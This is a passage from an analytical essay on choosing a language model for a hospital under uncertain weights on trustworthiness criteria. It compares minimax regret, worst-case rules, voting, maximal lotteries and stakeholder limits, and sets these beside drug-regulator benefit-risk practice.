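A supplier could exploit this rule by submitting a decoy model. Suppose the supplier of GPT-3.5 also submits a model that scores four points higher than GPT-3.5 on machine ethics, adversarial demonstrations and adversarial robustness, the same on out-of-distribution robustness, and 0 on everything else. No hospital would buy this model, because it always leaks private data. But under the 30% cap, adding it raises Llama-2's maximum regret from 23.0 to 26.6 while GPT-3.5's stays at 25.9, so GPT-3.5 wins. Removing dominated models would not remove the decoy, because it has the highest score on machine ethics and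 on adversarial demonstrations.

Submitting near-copies of a model has almost no effect on the other models' regret, though it can win a contest based on counting first places. Adding a second Llama-2 whose scores differ by a hundredth of a point can change another model's regret by at most a hundredth of a point. An extra model changes the others' regret only if it beats all the existing models under some permitted weighting.

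Menu dependence can also lead a hospital to switch models in a cycle. Suppose three models score (50, 50, 50), (48, 54, 48) and (52, 52, 46), and any weights are again allowed. A hospital that owns the first and compares it only with the second will switch, because the second is never more than 2 points behind and can be 4 ahead. For the same reason, it will then switch from the second to the third, and from the third back to the first. If it compared all three at once, each would have a maximum regret of 4.

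### Which axiom to give up

Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, compared rules of this kind by the axioms they satisfy. Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, refined the results. If criteria take the place of states and any weights are allowed, the worst-case rule and minimax regret share six properties:

- They rank all the options consistently.
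- The names of the models and criteria make no difference.
- A model that scores higher on every criterion ranks higher.
- An even mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either.
- Tiny changes in the scores do not overturn a clear preference.
- Listing the same criterion twice changes nothing.

The worst-case rule satisfies the axiom of *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, meaning that adding an option never changes the order of the others. Minimax regret satisfies only a weaker version, which applies when the new option is not uniquely best on any criterion.

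In return, minimax regret satisfies the full *independence* axiom, which requires that mixing every option in the same proportion with the same further option never changes their order. The worst-case rule guarantees this only if the further option has the same score on every criterion. Minimax regret also satisfies a closely related property that TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) calls bonus invariance, which requires that adding the same number of points to every model's score on one criterion does not change the choice. The worst-case rule violates this property, as the earlier example of a harder toxicity test showed.

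Puppe and Schlag prove that each rule is the only one with its combination of axioms. So no rule can have the six shared properties and the stronger version of both further axioms, since it would have to be both the worst-case rule and minimax regret. Averaging with equal weights satisfies both of the stronger axioms, but it fails the last property on the list because listing toxicity twice doubles its weight. Minimax regret has that property only when the weights are unrestricted. Under the 30% cap, listing toxicity twice would let it take up to 60% of the weight.

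The proofs also require that the possible scores on different criteria overlap. If every possible score on one group of criteria were below every possible score on another, the axioms would allow a rule that ignored one group. DecodingTrust meets this requirement because it scores every criterion from 0 to 100.

Defenders of minimax regret argue that how far a choice falls short should depend on what else was available. If a much less toxic model comes on the market, a hospital's choice of a more toxic one becomes harder to justify. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, goes further and treats violations of independence of irrelevant alternatives as the sign that someone perceives ambiguity. This is consistent with how regret is calculated. With a single exact weighting, minimising regret gives the same ranking as maximising the weighted score, so an extra option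 can reverse the order of two others only when the weights are uncertain.

This defence is convincing only if the hospital could have bought the extra model. It does not cover the decoy, because no critic could say the hospital should have chosen it. The evaluator should therefore apply any hard limits, such as those on privacy or toxicity, before calculating regret, and fix the list of candidates before looking at the results. Repeating the calculation with each rival removed in turn also helps. Under the 30% cap, Llama-2 still beats GPT-3.5 when GPT-4 is removed, and still beats GPT-4 when GPT-3.5 is removed.

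### Giving less influence to implausible weightings

Maximum regret can depend entirely on one extreme weighting, such as the one that gives machine ethics all the weight. A cap of 30% excludes such cases, but it also rules out a weight of 31% while fully allowing one of 30%. Halpern and Leung object to sharp boundaries like this in sets of probability distributions. They give each distribution in the set a number α between 0 and 1, with at least one distribution at 1, and multiply the regret under each distribution by its α before taking the maximum.

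An evaluator can use α to express how plausible each weighting of the criteria is. If every α is 1, the result is ordinary minimax regret. If one weighting has an α of 1 and the others have 0, the result is an ordinary weighted score. Between these extremes, a weighting that is half as plausible as another needs twice the regret to have the same influence.

Suppose the evaluator considers every weighting within the 30% cap fully plausible and gives all the others the same lower α. The adjusted maximum regrets are then

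- GPT-3.5: 25.9 or 33.0α, whichever is larger
- Llama-2: 23.0 or 45.8α, whichever is larger.

Llama-2 is the better choice if α is below about 0.56, and GPT-3.5 is better if it is higher. The panel now only has to decide whether extreme weightings are roughly half as plausible as moderate ones, rather than whether they are possible. This question is still vague, but a panel that considers extreme weightings far-fetched can answer it easily.

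When the uncertainty concerns facts, we can use evidence to set these numbers. Halpern and Leung describe a robot that drops a delivery of 1,000 cupcakes and knows that either one or ten broke. If it continues, it gains 10,000 if one cupcake broke and loses 10,000 if ten did. If it turns back, it gets nothing. If it checks the box first, it gains 5,001 if one broke and loses 4,999 if ten did. Checking has the smallest maximum regret, 4,999, compared with 10,000 for either continuing or turning back.

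The robot then learns that the first 100 cakes are intact. The probability of this is 90% if one cake broke and about 35% if ten did, so the α for ten broken cakes falls to about 0.39. The adjusted regret of continuing is then about 3,850, and the robot should continue without checking. No such evidence exists for value judgments, so an evaluator has to set α by asking people. The method is also still menu-dependent, because the regrets depend on which models are available.

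### Short lists of a fixed size

A hospital may be able to pilot only two or three models before buying one. The credal-set tests can return any number of models, so they don't suit this situation. Nakharutai and colleagues propose regret-based rules that return a list of at most k options. In these rules, an imagined adversary picks a rival option from outside the list. In the *minimax* version, the evaluator must commit to one option on the list before the adversary picks. In the *maximin* version, the adversary picks first and the evaluator can respond with any option on the list. For k = 1, both versions are the same as minimax regret.

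The maximin version fits a pilot better, since the hospital keeps every model on the list available. It also did better in simulations by Nakharutai and colleagues, who generated 500 problems, each with 20 options of which six were maximal, and asked for a list of six. The maximin version found exactly those six every time, while the minimax version did so in 44% of cases. The maximin version can take longer to compute because it may have to search through every possible list, whereas the minimax version stays fast for long lists. This hardly matters with eight models, which form only 28 pairs.

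Under the 30% cap, both versions choose GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 as the best pair. For any model left off the list, one of these two is never more than 5.0 points behind. The limit comes from GPT-4, which can beat Llama-2 by as much as 22.6 points but GPT-3.5 by at most 5.0.

Viappiani and Boutilier show that, under very general conditions, the best set of options to recommend is also the best set to ask someone to choose from. The evaluator could therefore show the panel the pair's two sets of scores, without the models' names, and ask which is better overall. Whichever model the panel picked would have a maximum regret of at most 5.0, which is lower than any of the three earlier questions guarantees. But the panel found this comparison too hard at the start, so the evaluator may have to ask about two or four criteria at a time. The panel can answer those questions, but the evaluator would learn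 less from the answers.

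## When several parties must accept the choice

Asking a panel which of two models is better works only if its members can agree on an answer. If they disagree too much, they can use a procedure that doesn't require them to agree on how much each harm matters. The parties can vote, the hospital can deploy a mixture of models, or each party can set limits that the system must meet.

### Letting people or criteria vote

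Suppose three reviewers at the hospital each care about one DecodingTrust criterion and rank the models by it.

| Reviewer's criterion | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Llama-2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Out-of-distribution robustness | GPT-4 | Llama-2 | GPT-3.5 |
| Machine ethics | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama-2 |

Two of the three prefer Llama-2 to GPT-3.5, two prefer GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and two prefer GPT-4 to Llama-2. This is a *Condorcet cycle*. Whichever model the hospital buys, there is another that a majority prefers.

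Criteria can also take the place of voters, with each measure, such as accuracy or speed, counting as a vote for the model that does better on it. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) looked for cycles in such votes using HELM MMLU results for 23 language models on exam questions in 57 subjects. On the formal logic questions, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and brevity.

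Cycles appeared in 51 of the 57 subjects. That figure overstates how common cycles are, because the search covered many combinations of three measures and three models, and a subject counted if any one combination produced a cycle. In a broader test of 198,702 combinations of subject, models and measures, majority voting gave a consistent ranking 93.65% of the time, compared with 66.64% for random rankings.

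Ordering the models by their average rank across criteria avoids cycles, but the result then depends on which models are on the list. Among the three models in the running example, Llama-2 and GPT-3.5 tie with an average rank of 1.875. Adding Vicuna, which no weighting favours, puts GPT-3.5 ahead, with an average rank of 2.125 to Llama-2's 2.25. Gordienko and colleagues tested this effect on the 15 most accurate models in each of 57 subjects, ranked by accuracy, speed and brevity. Adding one more model reversed the order of at least two of the original 15 in 44 subjects. In world history, Claude 3 Opus fell from third to fifth when they added a version of Llama-2 that was less accurate than all the others.

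Adding a near-copy of a model splits that model's wins when an evaluator counts first places, but helps the original when the evaluator averages ranks. If Meta submitted a copy of Llama-2 that was slightly worse on every criterion, GPT-3.5's average rank would worsen to 2.5 and Llama-2 would win. If OpenAI did the same with GPT-3.5, GPT-3.5 would win. Removing dominated models would eliminate these copies, but not a copy that was slightly better than the original on one criterion.

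No other voting rule avoids all such problems. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that if there are at least three options and voters may rank them in any way, only a dictatorship, in which one voter always decides, can meet all three of these conditions: the rule always produces a consistent ranking, it ranks one option above another whenever every voter does, and it orders any two options based only on how voters rank those two.

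### When majority voting is consistent

Arrow's theorem allows for every possible set of rankings, but real ones often have more structure. Gordienko and colleagues examine three conditions, each of which guarantees a consistent majority ranking, though the first two do so only when the number of voters is odd.

- *Single-peakedness*: the models fit on a line so that each voter has a favourite and ranks models lower the further they are from it in either direction.
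- *Group separability*: any set of three or more models splits into two groups, and every voter puts one whole group above the other, though voters may differ about which.
- *Near-consensus*: any two voters disagree about at most one pair of models.

With three models, rankings are single-peaked if one model is never last. The DecodingTrust scores narrowly fail this test because GPT-3.5 comes last on one criterion, out-of-distribution robustness. Majority voting on the other seven criteria ranks Llama-2 first, GPT-3.5 second and GPT-4 third. With all eight, Llama-2 beats GPT-3.5 by five criteria to three and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 by six to two, but Llama-2 only ties with GPT-4.

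In HELM MMLU, these conditions usually hold when the measures are similar, which is when the evaluator least needs them. The rankings were single-peaked in 99.98% of cases when all three measures were versions of accuracy, but in only 39.79% when one measured accuracy and two measured efficiency. Conflicting trustworthiness criteria are probably more like the second case.

If the conditions fail, the evaluator can still check whether the majority ranking is consistent and, if not, whether one model beats every other. If none does, Gordienko and colleagues recommend a shortlist, the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. They applied this procedure to classifiers tested on 80 datasets. Only four datasets met one of the conditions, but 40 gave a consistent ranking and another 21 had a model that beat all the rest. For 18 of the remaining 19, the shortlist was smaller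 than the full list.

Voting still uses weights, because giving each criterion one vote treats them all as equally important. Like counting wins across weightings, it also ignores margins, so Llama-2's 2.1-point lead over GPT-3.5 on out-of-distribution robustness counts as much as GPT-3.5's 46-point lead on machine ethics. This makes voting a poor way to handle harms to particular people. If each patient group had one vote, a model could win while being dangerous to a group that was outvoted.

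### How hard the rankings are to rig

A developer can also raise a model's rank by training it on the test questions. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) treat each task as a voter and training on it as a bribe that moves the developer's model to the top of that voter's ranking. They prove that finding the cheapest set of tasks to train on is NP-hard if the benchmark uses average ranks or mean win rate (how often a model beats its rivals), so no known method solves every case efficiently. This difficulty offers little protection in practice, because standard software solved the cases they tried.

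They then calculated how many tasks each model would need to train on to reach first place, assuming that training on a task produces a perfect score on it. The table gives the median share of tasks.

| Ranking rule | HELM MMLU (57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 reasoning tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 28% | 54% |
| Median score | 40% | 50% |
| Pairwise majority | 51% | 50% |
| Mean win rate | 78% | 92% |

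Models already near the top need to train on far fewer subjects to reach first place. On MMLU, 14% of the models could reach first place after training on five subjects or fewer when ranked by average score, compared with 5% when ranked by mean win rate.

DecodingTrust shows the same difference between average scores and average ranks. A perfect toxicity score would raise GPT-4's average score to 76.6, above Llama-2's 74.7, but would only produce a three-way tie by average rank. Rules based on rank are therefore harder to rig by training on the test, though they are more vulnerable to someone submitting extra models.

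### Replacing one model with a mixture

In the cycle among the three reviewers, every model loses to some other model. A mixture that sends a third of conversations to each model loses to none of them, because on average it ties with each one. This mixture is a *maximal lottery*. To find one, the evaluator records a margin M(i, j) for every pair of models, which is the share of votes for i minus the share for j. The evaluator then chooses the probabilities p that make the mixture's lowest average margin against any single model as high as possible.

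Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, point out that pooling everyone's votes can hide a group that the winner serves badly. In their *robust lottery*, each group k has its own margins Mₖ and a weight wₖ, and the evaluator allows a set W of group weights:

choose p to maximise the minimum, over w in W and rivals j, of Σₖ wₖ Σᵢ pᵢMₖ(i, j).

This is the worst-case rule with groups of people in place of criteria. A number ρ sets the size of W, by allowing up to a fraction ρ of the weight to move away from the groups' actual shares. At ρ = 0 the result is an ordinary maximal lottery. At ρ = 1 any weights are possible, and the problem becomes a short linear program:

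maximise t

subject to Σᵢ pᵢMₖ(i, j) ≥ t for every group k and rival j,

where the probabilities are non-negative and sum to 1.

Their example has three models. English speakers prefer model 1 to both others and model 2 to model 3, always by 80% to 20%. Spanish speakers agree except that they prefer model 3 to model 1, again by 80% to 20%. If the hospital used only model 1, it would win just 20% of Spanish speakers' comparisons with model 3. Solving the program gives a lottery that picks model 1 two thirds of the time and model 2 one third of the time. This lottery wins at least 40% of comparisons with any model in either language. It lowers the win rate guaranteed for English speakers to 40%, from 50% with model 1 alone. No lottery can guarantee more than 50%, because every lottery wins exactly 50% of comparisons with itself.

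Khalaf and colleagues applied the method to LMArena, a website where people compare two models' answers to their own prompts. They grouped 37,109 votes on 23 models by the language of the prompt: English, Polish, Russian or Chinese. The ordinary maximal lottery gave all the probability to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The robust lottery divided it among Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4, and had a higher win rate in the worst-served language. On votes set aside for testing, increasing ρ helped the worst-served groups and slightly hurt the best-served ones. Adding weaker copies of a model does not change the other models' probabilities, so a supplier gains nothing by submitting them.

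The exact mixture is less certain than the general result, because seven in ten votes were on English prompts and some comparisons in other languages have very few votes. The preference for Gemini 2.0 Flash over Opus 4 on Chinese prompts, for example, is based on five votes. The votes also record which answer people liked, which may be a poor measure of harm.

A more basic objection is that a hospital can see which language a patient is writing in, so it can choose a model or mixture for each language separately. With enough votes in each language, that would guarantee every group 50%, the most a shared mixture could achieve. A shared mixture makes more sense when the hospital cannot tell which group a patient belongs to.

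### Limits instead of weights

Many organisations ask their safety team or regulator whether a proposed system is acceptable, rather than asking for weights. *Learning Lotteries with Minimal Stakeholder Violations from Membership Queries* (Teh and Goldberg, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot with two versions. The strict version gives a harmful reply to 0.2% of risky prompts and refuses 12% of harmless requests. The lenient version gives a harmful reply to 1% of risky prompts and refuses 2% of harmless requests. A safety team allows at most 0.5% harmful replies, and a hospital that uses the chatbot allows at most 9% refusals, so neither version satisfies both.

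If a share s of conversations goes to the strict version at random, the rates in per cent are

harmful replies: 0.2s + 1(1 − s) = 1 − 0.8s

refusals: 12s + 2(1 − s) = 2 + 10s.

The safety team's limit requires s to be at least 62.5%, and the hospital's requires it to be at most 70%, so any share in between meets both. If a regulator then caps harmful replies at 0.3%, s must be at least 87.5%, and no mixture satisfies all three limits.

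| Share sent to the strict version | Harmful replies | Refusals | Who rejects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00% | 2.0% | Safety team, regulator |
| 62.5% | 0.50% | 8.3% | Regulator |
| 66.7% | 0.47% | 8.7% | Regulator |
| 70% | 0.44% | 9.0% | Regulator |
| 87.5% | 0.30% | 10.8% | Hospital |
| 100% | 0.20% | 12.0% | Hospital |

The same approach works on the DecodingTrust scores. Suppose one party demands at least 80 on privacy and another at least 65 on machine ethics. None of the three models meets both minimums, but sending 40% of conversations to Llama-2 and the rest to GPT-3.5 gives average scores of 81.0 on privacy and 68.1 on machine ethics. Neither party has to decide how many points of machine ethics a point of privacy is worth.

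Stakeholders may be unable to state their limits as numbers, and a customer may refuse to share its private test data. Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026), in *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, show how to use only yes-or-no answers about proposed mixtures. With two versions, the developer can repeatedly halve the range containing the point where a stakeholder's answer changes, and seven questions locate that limit to within one percentage point. With m versions, m − 1 such turning points are enough to work out a stakeholder's whole requirement.

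The developer doesn't need to do this for everyone. It proposes a mixture and asks the stakeholders in turn until one rejects it. It then works out that stakeholder's requirement, proposes a mixture that meets all the requirements found so far, and asks the stakeholders again. The process ends when everyone accepts or when no mixture can meet all the known requirements. In one example with three options and three stakeholders, each option fails on its own, but a mixture of 25%, 60% and 15% satisfies everyone. If no mixture can satisfy everyone, the requirements of at most m stakeholders are enough to prove it. For the chatbot, no mixture meets both the hospital's and the regulator's requirements, so the developer needs a better version or a concession from one of them.

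### When someone's limit must give way

If the developer has to release something anyway, Teh and Goldberg propose the mixture that the fewest stakeholders reject. In the table, only the regulator rejects a share of 66.7% and only the hospital rejects a share of 87.5%, so the two tie under this rule. The developer probably has no legal right to overrule the regulator, so it should treat the regulator's cap as fixed and count rejections only among the other stakeholders. The count also ignores how far a mixture misses each limit. Teh and Goldberg chose to count rejections because a mixture with a small total shortfall can still narrowly miss many stakeholders' limits.

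Finding the best mixture is hard in general but quick when there are only a few versions. Often the bigger problem is that the developer cannot ask everyone. In simulations with 500 stakeholders and three versions, Teh and Goldberg sampled 120 stakeholders at random and chose the best mixture for them. That mixture averaged fewer than ten more rejections than the best possible one. The sample size needed for a given percentage error does not grow with the number of stakeholders.

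By contrast, a developer that always consults the same people cannot guarantee that anyone else will accept its choice. Teh and Goldberg prove that with three or more versions and n stakeholders, consulting a fixed group of K can lead to n − K more rejections than necessary, no matter how many questions each person answers. This worst case arose only in an example they built to produce it, but a developer that consults only its own teams and largest customers cannot rule it out.

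### Who bears the risk in a mixture

All these limits apply to averages. If the chatbot receives 10,000 risky prompts and sends two thirds of them to the strict version, about 47 get harmful replies. The lenient version gives 33 of those replies, although it handles only a third of the prompts. A patient sent to the lenient version is five times as likely to get a harmful reply as one sent to the strict version. If the safety team's 0.5% limit applied to each version separately, only the strict version would pass, and the hospital would reject it for refusing too much.

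Teh and Goldberg acknowledge that their model leaves out requirements about the spread of outcomes. One example is a limit on the worst 5% of replies, like the tail score described earlier. A mixture's worst replies come disproportionately from its worse AI model, so its tail score is not the average of the AI models' tail scores.

If the developer draws lots once for each patient, a third of patients get the riskier version every time. If it draws for each conversation, everyone faces the same odds, but an attacker who keeps starting new conversations has an 87% chance of reaching the lenient version within five attempts. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) makes the same point about repeated attempts on randomised classifiers, and adds that treating one person differently on different occasions seems unfair. Removing the randomness can also be unfair, since an earlier method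 of removing it typically gave similar people very different predictions.

The case for randomising is strongest when a resource is scarce. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) argues that drawing lots can reduce systemic exclusion, in which the same people repeatedly lose out. It also warns that randomising would be unjust in some areas, such as criminal justice. The argument applies only partly to chatbots. A mixture can stop one model's blind spots from always harming the same patients, but the strict version is not scarce, and the hospital could give it to everyone if it accepted more refusals.

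*Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) objects that the people a lottery harms are "simply the ones who were unlucky", not those about whom the system was least certain. The paper also describes a lottery that equalises error rates between two groups by making decisions worse for the better-served group, which helps nobody. The chatbot mixture avoids this second problem because it trades harmful replies against refusals. The first objection fully applies, however, because the patients who get the lenient version are no less vulnerable than the others.

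A better design would choose the version according to how risky each prompt looks. Suppose a filter sends 90% of risky prompts and 10% of harmless ones to the strict version, and everything else to the lenient one. If the two versions' error rates stayed the same, harmful replies would fall to 0.28% and refusals to 3%. That would meet all three limits, whereas no random mixture could meet both the regulator's and the hospital's. But the error rates might change, because the risky prompts the filter misses may be the ones the lenient version handles worst. The hospital would therefore have to test the filter and both versions together.

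## Making and defending a high-stakes choice

### What high stakes change

Some harms, such as a leaked medical record, cannot be undone even if a hospital replaces the model within days. Waiting is therefore more attractive than it seems from average scores, because a hospital that waits can still deploy the model later.

Good and bad luck in individual errors even out over many decisions, so a hospital with 100,000 conversations a month can predict its failure rate fairly well. People often defend average scores on this basis, but the argument does not apply to the weights given to different harms. A hospital that gives privacy too little weight repeats that mistake in every conversation, and it may choose a model only once in several years.

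The hospital also owes an explanation to the people it harms. A patient whose record leaked had no say in how much weight the hospital gave each harm, and may disagree with its weighting. The hospital needs a reason it could have given before the leak, so it needs to write that reason down when it chooses a system.

Finally, the options should include buying nothing. Drug assessments usually include a placebo, which sometimes rates better than a drug. Angelis and Phillips's *Advancing structured decision-making in drug regulation at the FDA and EMA* describes a comparison of treatments for overactive bladder in which two drugs did worse than the placebo because their poor safety outweighed their modest benefits. The European Medicines Agency's *Benefit-risk methodology project Work package 3 report* (2011) also lists restricting a drug's use and suspending it as options to assess.

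To score "deploy none" fairly, the hospital needs a criterion for benefit. On the DecodingTrust criteria alone, having no model means having no failures, so "deploy none" would score 100 on everything and always win. Suppose the hospital adds a benefit criterion with weight b, on which "deploy none" scores 0 and a fully useful model scores 100. The other eight criteria share the remaining weight. A fully useful model whose weighted score on those eight is S then beats "deploy none" if

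b > (100 − S) / (200 − S).

With equal weights on the eight criteria, Llama-2's safety score S is 74.7, so benefit must have more than about 20% of the total weight for deploying Llama-2 to beat "deploy none". The threshold is lower if patients without a hospital assistant would turn to something riskier, because "deploy none" should then score below 100 on safety.

A restricted version provides less benefit, so it has to be safer by enough to compensate. If b is 30% and limiting the assistant to appointments and directions keeps 60% of the benefit, the restriction is worthwhile only if it raises S by more than 17 points. Collecting more evidence is worth the delay only if some possible result would change the decision.

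### The verdicts side by side

The table shows what each rule recommends for the eight DecodingTrust models.

| Rule | Any weights | 30% cap |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score at equal weights | Llama-2 (74.7) | Llama-2 (74.7) |
| Most wins in uniform random draws | Llama-2 (60.9% of draws) | Llama-2 |
| Worst-case rule | GPT-3.5 (lowest score 47.0) | GPT-3.5 (lowest score 59.5) |
| Minimax regret | GPT-3.5 (33.0) | Llama-2 (23.0) |
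| E-admissibility | All but Alpaca and Vicuna | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-2 |
| Maximality | All but Alpaca | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-2, Vicuna |

The first four rules each select one model, and none selects GPT-4. The choice is between Llama-2 and GPT-3.5, and the cap changes the result only for minimax regret. It hardly changes how often Llama-2 beats GPT-3.5, which is under 62.7% of all weightings and about 64% of those that satisfy the cap.

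### Could the hospital defend the choice in public?

Even a mathematically sound rule can give the hospital a poor answer to a complaint. The next table applies the same four tests to each rule, using the 30% cap.

| Rule and choice | What it assumes about the weights | What would reverse the choice | How a vendor could exploit it | What a harmed patient could object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights: Llama-2 | The average weighting is right | Giving machine ethics 17% instead of 12.5% | Lobby to split a criterion on which its model does well | The number of criteria decided how much my injury counted |
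| Most wins: Llama-2 | The random draws are a fair sample of priorities | Adding near-copies of Llama-2 | Submit altered copies of a rival's open model | A disastrous loss counted no more than a narrow one |
| Worst case: GPT-3.5 | Every weighting in the set deserves protection | A cap below about 15% | Influence how hard each test is | Under priorities you accepted, Llama-2 was up to 25.9 points better |
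| E-admissibility: any of the three | Only that the set is right | A new statement that rules out the supporting weighting | Point to the one weighting that favours its model | You could have found that weighting after choosing |
| Minimax regret: Llama-2 | Every weighting in the set deserves protection | Agreeing that machine ethics matters at least as much as toxicity | Submit a decoy | The choice depended on which other models were for sale |

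The altered copies are a realistic threat because Meta publishes Llama-2's weights, so anyone can modify the model and submit the result.

Some patients will say that the hospital should have bought another model. The hospital can answer them best if it chose by minimax regret, which limits how much better any rival could have been under the priorities the hospital accepted. Others will say that nobody should have faced such a risk at all. The hospital cannot answer that complaint by comparing models, so it must also have minimum standards and have considered not deploying any model.

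E-admissibility works better as a minimum requirement than as a complete defence. A hospital will struggle to justify buying a model if it cannot name any acceptable weighting of the harms under which that model ranks first.

### How drug assessors tried random weights

Drug regulators have a similar problem, since every medicine has benefits and side effects that are hard to compare. PROTECT, a European partnership of public bodies and drug companies, appraised the method of sampling weights for making these comparisons in *SMAA (Stochastic Multi-attribute Acceptability Analysis)*. It found the results simple to read but the method harder to carry out, and recommended further appraisal.

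One of the trials compared three weight-loss drugs (rimonabant, sibutramine and orlistat) and a placebo. The five criteria were weight loss, cholesterol, depression, cardiovascular death, and constipation or diarrhoea. PROTECT's *Stochastic Multi-criteria Acceptability Analysis (SMAA)* describes four versions of the analysis, each with 100,000 random draws and different information about the weights. The table shows the weights before the analysts rescaled them to sum to 1.

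| Information | Weights | Sibutramine comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | Anything from 0 to 1 | 74% |
| Range | For example, weight loss 0.5 to 1 and cardiovascular death 0.1 to 0.4 | 82% |
| Rank | Weight loss, cholesterol, depression, cardiovascular death, constipation or diarrhoea | 82% |
| Specific | 0.8, 0.4, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.6, in the same order | 83% |

*Benefit*, the full report on the case, gives 66% instead of 74% for missing weights (Juhaeri, Amzal and colleagues, 2013). Either way, sibutramine ranked first in all four versions, followed by rimonabant, orlistat and the placebo.

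By then, regulators had taken the top two drugs off the European market. Rimonabant had caused psychiatric problems. The European Medicines Agency had recommended suspending sibutramine after the SCOUT trial of nearly 10,000 patients found more non-fatal heart attacks and strokes among those who took it. Most of the patients should not have been taking the drug under its official instructions, but the agency considered the results relevant because obese people often have a high risk of heart disease. It also noted that the weight loss was modest and might not last.

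Changing the weights could not have revealed this problem. The model's heart criterion covered only deaths, while the agency was mainly concerned about events that patients survived. Juhaeri and colleagues list SCOUT among the available data but do not mark it as included in the model. The evidence they did use was extremely weak. PROTECT's *Indirect Treatment Comparison (ITC)* gives an odds ratio of 2.34 for cardiovascular harm from sibutramine, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 232. The data were therefore compatible with the drug preventing almost all such harm or multiplying its odds more than two hundredfold.

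The weights were questionable too. After rescaling, the specific weights gave cardiovascular death 8% and constipation or diarrhoea 24%. Juhaeri and colleagues call these weights hypothetical, and the weights match poorly with the project's own survey of 166 lay people. Respondents would give up 2.8 percentage points in the share of patients who lost a tenth of their body weight to avoid one percentage point of cardiovascular conditions, but only 1.0 to avoid one point of gastrointestinal conditions. Agreement between the four versions is therefore weak support for sibutramine, although the project was testing a method and did not recommend the drug.

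PROTECT used the method more convincingly on warfarin, which prevents strokes but can cause bleeding. The probability that warfarin was better than no treatment was about 99% or more. That result would change only if a minor bleed mattered more than a death or disabling stroke, and a major bleed several times as much. Readers don't need to understand the sampling to judge whether those priorities are reasonable. A hospital could justify its choice of model in the same way, by describing the priorities that would have led it to choose a different one.

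### What regulators adopted

Between October 2010 and February 2011, the European Medicines Agency tested weighted scores with national regulators in France, Britain, the Netherlands, Germany and Spain. In each country, four to six people familiar with a drug under review spent a day building a model of its benefits and risks. They set swing weights, then changed the weights and data to see whether the result held. The exercises did not influence the official assessments.

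The European Medicines Agency asked participants to rate their usual process beforehand and the modelling afterwards. Among the 19 people who answered both times, the modelling scored an average of 1.12 points higher on a seven-point scale. The largest difference, 2.95 points, was for how easily they could test different perspectives. This shows that the regulators liked the workshops, but not that the workshops led to better decisions. The facilitators did not record the reasons for the weights, and estimated that doing so would have taken another hour or two.

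Regulators' disagreement about belimumab, a treatment for lupus, shows why reasons matter. Some feared serious side effects that had not appeared in the trials. Angelis and Phillips report that with 16% of the weight on this possibility, the low dose scored 42, the placebo 40 and the high dose 38. When the group set that weight to zero, the high dose scored 46 and the other two 33 each. Comparing the results helped to resolve the disagreement. Three months later, the agency's committee gave the drug a positive opinion, though it had not seen the model.

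The group changed a weight because of evidence about how likely the harm was, but a weight should express how bad the harm would be. Angelis and Phillips say that experts are often happy to give less weight to criteria with poor data. This is dangerous in a high-stakes decision because a serious harm that nobody has studied properly counts for very little. With sibutramine, it would have reduced the influence of heart risk just when regulators most needed to investigate it. The hospital should keep the weight and show the uncertainty in the score.

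The European Medicines Agency's *Benefit-risk methodology project Work package 4 report* (2012) recommended full weighted models mainly for difficult or contentious cases. It also proposed a chart showing how far each weight must move before a different option wins. A red bar means a move of less than 5 percentage points, yellow means 5 to 15, and green means more than 15. If the hospital started from equal weights, the chart for Llama-2 would look like this.

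| Criterion | Change that makes GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 win | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Machine ethics | 4.1 points up | Red |
| Toxicity | 6.4 points down | Yellow |
| Adversarial demonstrations | 7.1 points up | Yellow |
| Privacy | 7.9 points down | Yellow |
| Fairness | 9.8 points down | Yellow |
| Adversarial robustness | 24.9 points up | Green |
| Out-of-distribution robustness | 27.6 points up | Green |
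| Stereotype bias | None | No bar |

A simpler tool called the Effects Table became standard practice. It lists a drug's main benefits and harms, the data on each and the remaining uncertainties. Kouroumalis (2017), in *EMA experience on the use of the B/R to the effect table*, reports that the agency began including it in assessment reports in early 2015. Assessors found that the table made reports clearer, but some complained that it added work or did not reflect how the committee interpreted the data.

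The table can also connect an uncertainty to an action. The European Medicines Agency's *Benefit-risk methodology project Update on work package 5* (2014) gives the example of a cancer drug that might work less well in patients without a certain mutation, and proposes studying those patients further after approval. The example also restricts the drug to aggressive disease that causes symptoms, because of side effects that include a possible heart risk.

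The agency accepts weighted models from drug companies but does not require them. Its American counterpart, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), also relies mainly on a written framework without weights. In *Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis for Benefit-Risk Analysis by National Regulatory Authorities*, Chisholm, Sharry and Phillips (2022) report that the FDA first used a weighted model in a decision about ticagrelor, a drug that reduces the risk of heart attacks. The model covered six outcomes, from death to major bleeding, and supported wider use of the drug, which the FDA then approved.

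Regulators therefore made the evidence table routine and left the weights optional. Their experience supports showing the scores and uncertainties before any total. These trials didn't test worst-case rules or minimax regret, so they provide little evidence about whether either would work in practice.

### Hard limits before weights

A hard limit removes an option that falls below a minimum on one criterion, however well it does on the others. Steinle gives the example of an intruder detection system, which is useless even with perfect accuracy if its alarm comes too late.

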